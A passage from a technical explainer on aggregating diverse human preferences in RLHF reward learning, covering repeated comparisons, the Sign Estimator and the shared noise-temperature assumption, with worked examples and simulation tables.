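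These worst cases don't show how much utility real training loses. The exponential example depends on comparing replies that the language model rarely produces, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how well RLHF does when the compared replies come from the model itself. The bibliography of *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) lists a later paper by Haghtalab and others whose title is more favourable, describing RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

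### Asking the same person again

If each user answered every question many times, we could fit each user separately. In the first example, the log-odds would be 5 for a quarter of the users and −1.5 for the rest. Their average is 0.125, and dividing by β gives the correct 0.025. The pooled fit goes wrong because it averages the choice probabilities before taking the log-odds.

Aiyer and Shao study how many times a user must repeat a comparison in order to rank several language models by average utility across users and tasks. A user compares the same two models on the same task d times. They prove that d must grow in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between any two models. This holds however many users take part, and the same rate is also sufficient.

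Suppose a user prefers the first model with probability p. The chance of any particular sequence of d answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most d, so the answers of a large population determine only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^d across users. The utility gap is (1/β) × log(p/(1 − p)), which is not a polynomial, so two populations can have the same d averages and opposite rankings. The largest gap in average utility that the answers can fail to detect shrinks exponentially with d. Each extra repetition multiplies it by roughly tanh(β/4), which is 0.24 for β = 1 but 0.85 for β = 5.

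To show that this many repetitions are enough, Aiyer and Shao write the utility gap as an infinite sum:

(1/β) × [(p − (1 − p)) + (p² − (1 − p)²)/2 + (p³ − (1 − p)³)/3 + …].

Since p^k is the probability that the first model wins k times in a row, d answers are enough to estimate the first d terms without bias, and the remaining terms shrink exponentially. The more obvious method is to estimate each user's gap by maximum likelihood, keep the estimates between −1 and 1, and average them. This needs on the order of 1/Δ² repetitions, because random errors can only lower the estimate for a user whose true gap is 1, and adding more users doesn't remove that bias.

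The number of repetitions grows only logarithmically, but it can still be large. In the first example, the sum needs about 80 terms to favour x, so each user would have to answer the same question about 80 times. Far fewer repetitions are needed in Aiyer and Shao's experiments, which used β = 1. The table gives the first number of repetitions they tried that led to the correct ranking of five models, given enough users. "Corrected averaging" adjusts each maximum-likelihood estimate for its bias before averaging. "Random stopping" asks each user a random number of times and gives more weight to the later terms of the sum, which fewer users reach.

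| Population | Simple averaging | Corrected averaging | Sum of d terms | Random stopping (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, moderate disagreement, Δ = 0.015 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Simulated, strong disagreement, Δ = 0.015 | 512 | 12 | 4 | 1.8 |
| Simulated, strong disagreement, Δ = 0.002 | 24,576 | 16 | 12 | 2.2 |
| Based on Arena votes, actual mix of tasks, Δ = 0.005 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Based on Arena votes, difficult mix of tasks, Δ = 0.005 | 96 | 16 | 4 | 1.8 |

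For the last two rows, Aiyer and Shao sorted real prompts into 30 groups and used the votes to estimate how the five models' relative performance varied between groups, but they set the average utilities themselves. With the actual mix of tasks, one answer per user was enough. Simple averaging failed only when they changed the mix to make it fail, giving some groups up to five times their actual weight and others as little as a fifth.

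Repetition doesn't remove the need for many users. Even with 32 repetitions, on the difficult mix, the sum of d terms gave the correct ranking in 60% of simulations with 100,000 combinations of user and task, and in 99.95% with a million. Simple averaging was right in 3% of simulations with 100,000 and never with a million, because it converges on the wrong ranking as the data grows.

All of this assumes that repeated answers are independent. Someone who sees the same two replies four times in a row will probably remember their first answer and repeat it, and so seem much more decided than they are. Asking different questions avoids this problem but requires assumptions about how the answers are related. For example, Halpern and colleagues report that if utilities are weighted sums of known features, then under mild conditions two comparisons per person can be enough to determine the whole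 distribution of preferences.

### The Sign Estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid repetition by assuming that people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average. Under this assumption, for everyone who likes a reply more than average by some amount, someone else likes it less than average by the same amount. The distortions on the two sides then cancel, and x wins more than half of its comparisons with y exactly when its average utility is higher.

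Under this assumption the majority is right about every pair, but the win rates still give the wrong sizes for the gaps. An ordinary pooled fit matches those sizes as closely as it can, and this can distort the ranking when one reward function has to fit many pairs. The Sign Estimator instead fits the reward function to agree with as many individual answers as possible, regardless of how large the predicted gaps are. It needs no information about who gave which answer, and engineers can use it by changing only the formula they minimise.

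Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. For 43,834 pairs of replies, a language model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one reply to the other. The researchers converted these probabilities into utilities and averaged them to get the correct answer. They then generated individual choices and compared the methods. With 200,000 choices, the angle between the learned reward and the true average was about 63° for the ordinary pooled fit and 41° for the Sign Estimator, where 0° is perfect and 90° means the two are unrelated. The learned reward disagreed with the average utility on 12 or 13% of pairs under the pooled fit and 8% under the Sign Estimator. The Sign Estimator did better even though the simulated people did not satisfy its symmetry assumption, so it can tolerate some violations.

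It doesn't work for all of them. In the first example, a quarter of the users are 0.975 above the average and three quarters are 0.325 below it. The Sign Estimator uses the 38.5% win rate and picks y, as the ordinary fit does. An observer with only one answer per user also can't test the assumption on that pair, because a symmetric population could produce the same 38.5%.

### The shared β

Gölz and colleagues assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, as do Aiyer and Shao. This limits how much a small group can have at stake. Without that limit, the loss in average utility can be arbitrarily large. Suppose β = 1, 70% of users gain 1 from a reply, and 30% lose 10. The reply wins 51% of its comparisons, although it lowers average utility by 2.3. It would still win 51% if each user in the minority lost 1,000.

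Assuming that utilities lie between 0 and 1 is weaker than the zero–one rule, because someone who cares little may have utilities only between 0 and 0.1. The shared β makes utilities comparable between people, as it did in the separate fits for Ana and Ben.

Aouad and colleagues don't limit utilities, but they assume everyone's choices are equally noisy, which has the same effect. Their test relies on this assumption too. When they converted probabilities into utilities, simulated people whose probabilities were closer to 0% and 100% counted as caring more, so the "true" average was already in units of choice noise. Echenique and colleagues note that the shared threshold in their response-time method also amounts to a common temperature.

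Suppose we asked every user in the first example the same question a million times. We would then know that the log-odds are 5 for a quarter of them and −1.5 for the others. Each row of the table fits these answers perfectly.

| Assumption | β (first group, second group) | Gain from x for the first group | Loss from x for the second group | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally noisy | 5, 5 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.025 |
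| The first group is half as noisy | 10, 5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Everyone has the same range | 5, 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

In every row the utilities can lie between 0 and 1. A shared β of 5 would prove too low if some user had log-odds above 5, but raising it for everyone would fix the model without changing the ranking. No set of answers could establish that the first group is half as noisy as the second. The log(1/Δ) repetitions are therefore enough to find the average only after someone has decided that equal noise means equal stakes, which is an ethical judgement or an assumption about psychology. Gölz and colleagues mention an earlier result that the best policy can't be determined when the relationship between rewards and choice probabilities is unknown. They prove that it can remain undetermined even when that relationship is known, because people differ, and asking each person more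 questions solves only this second problem.
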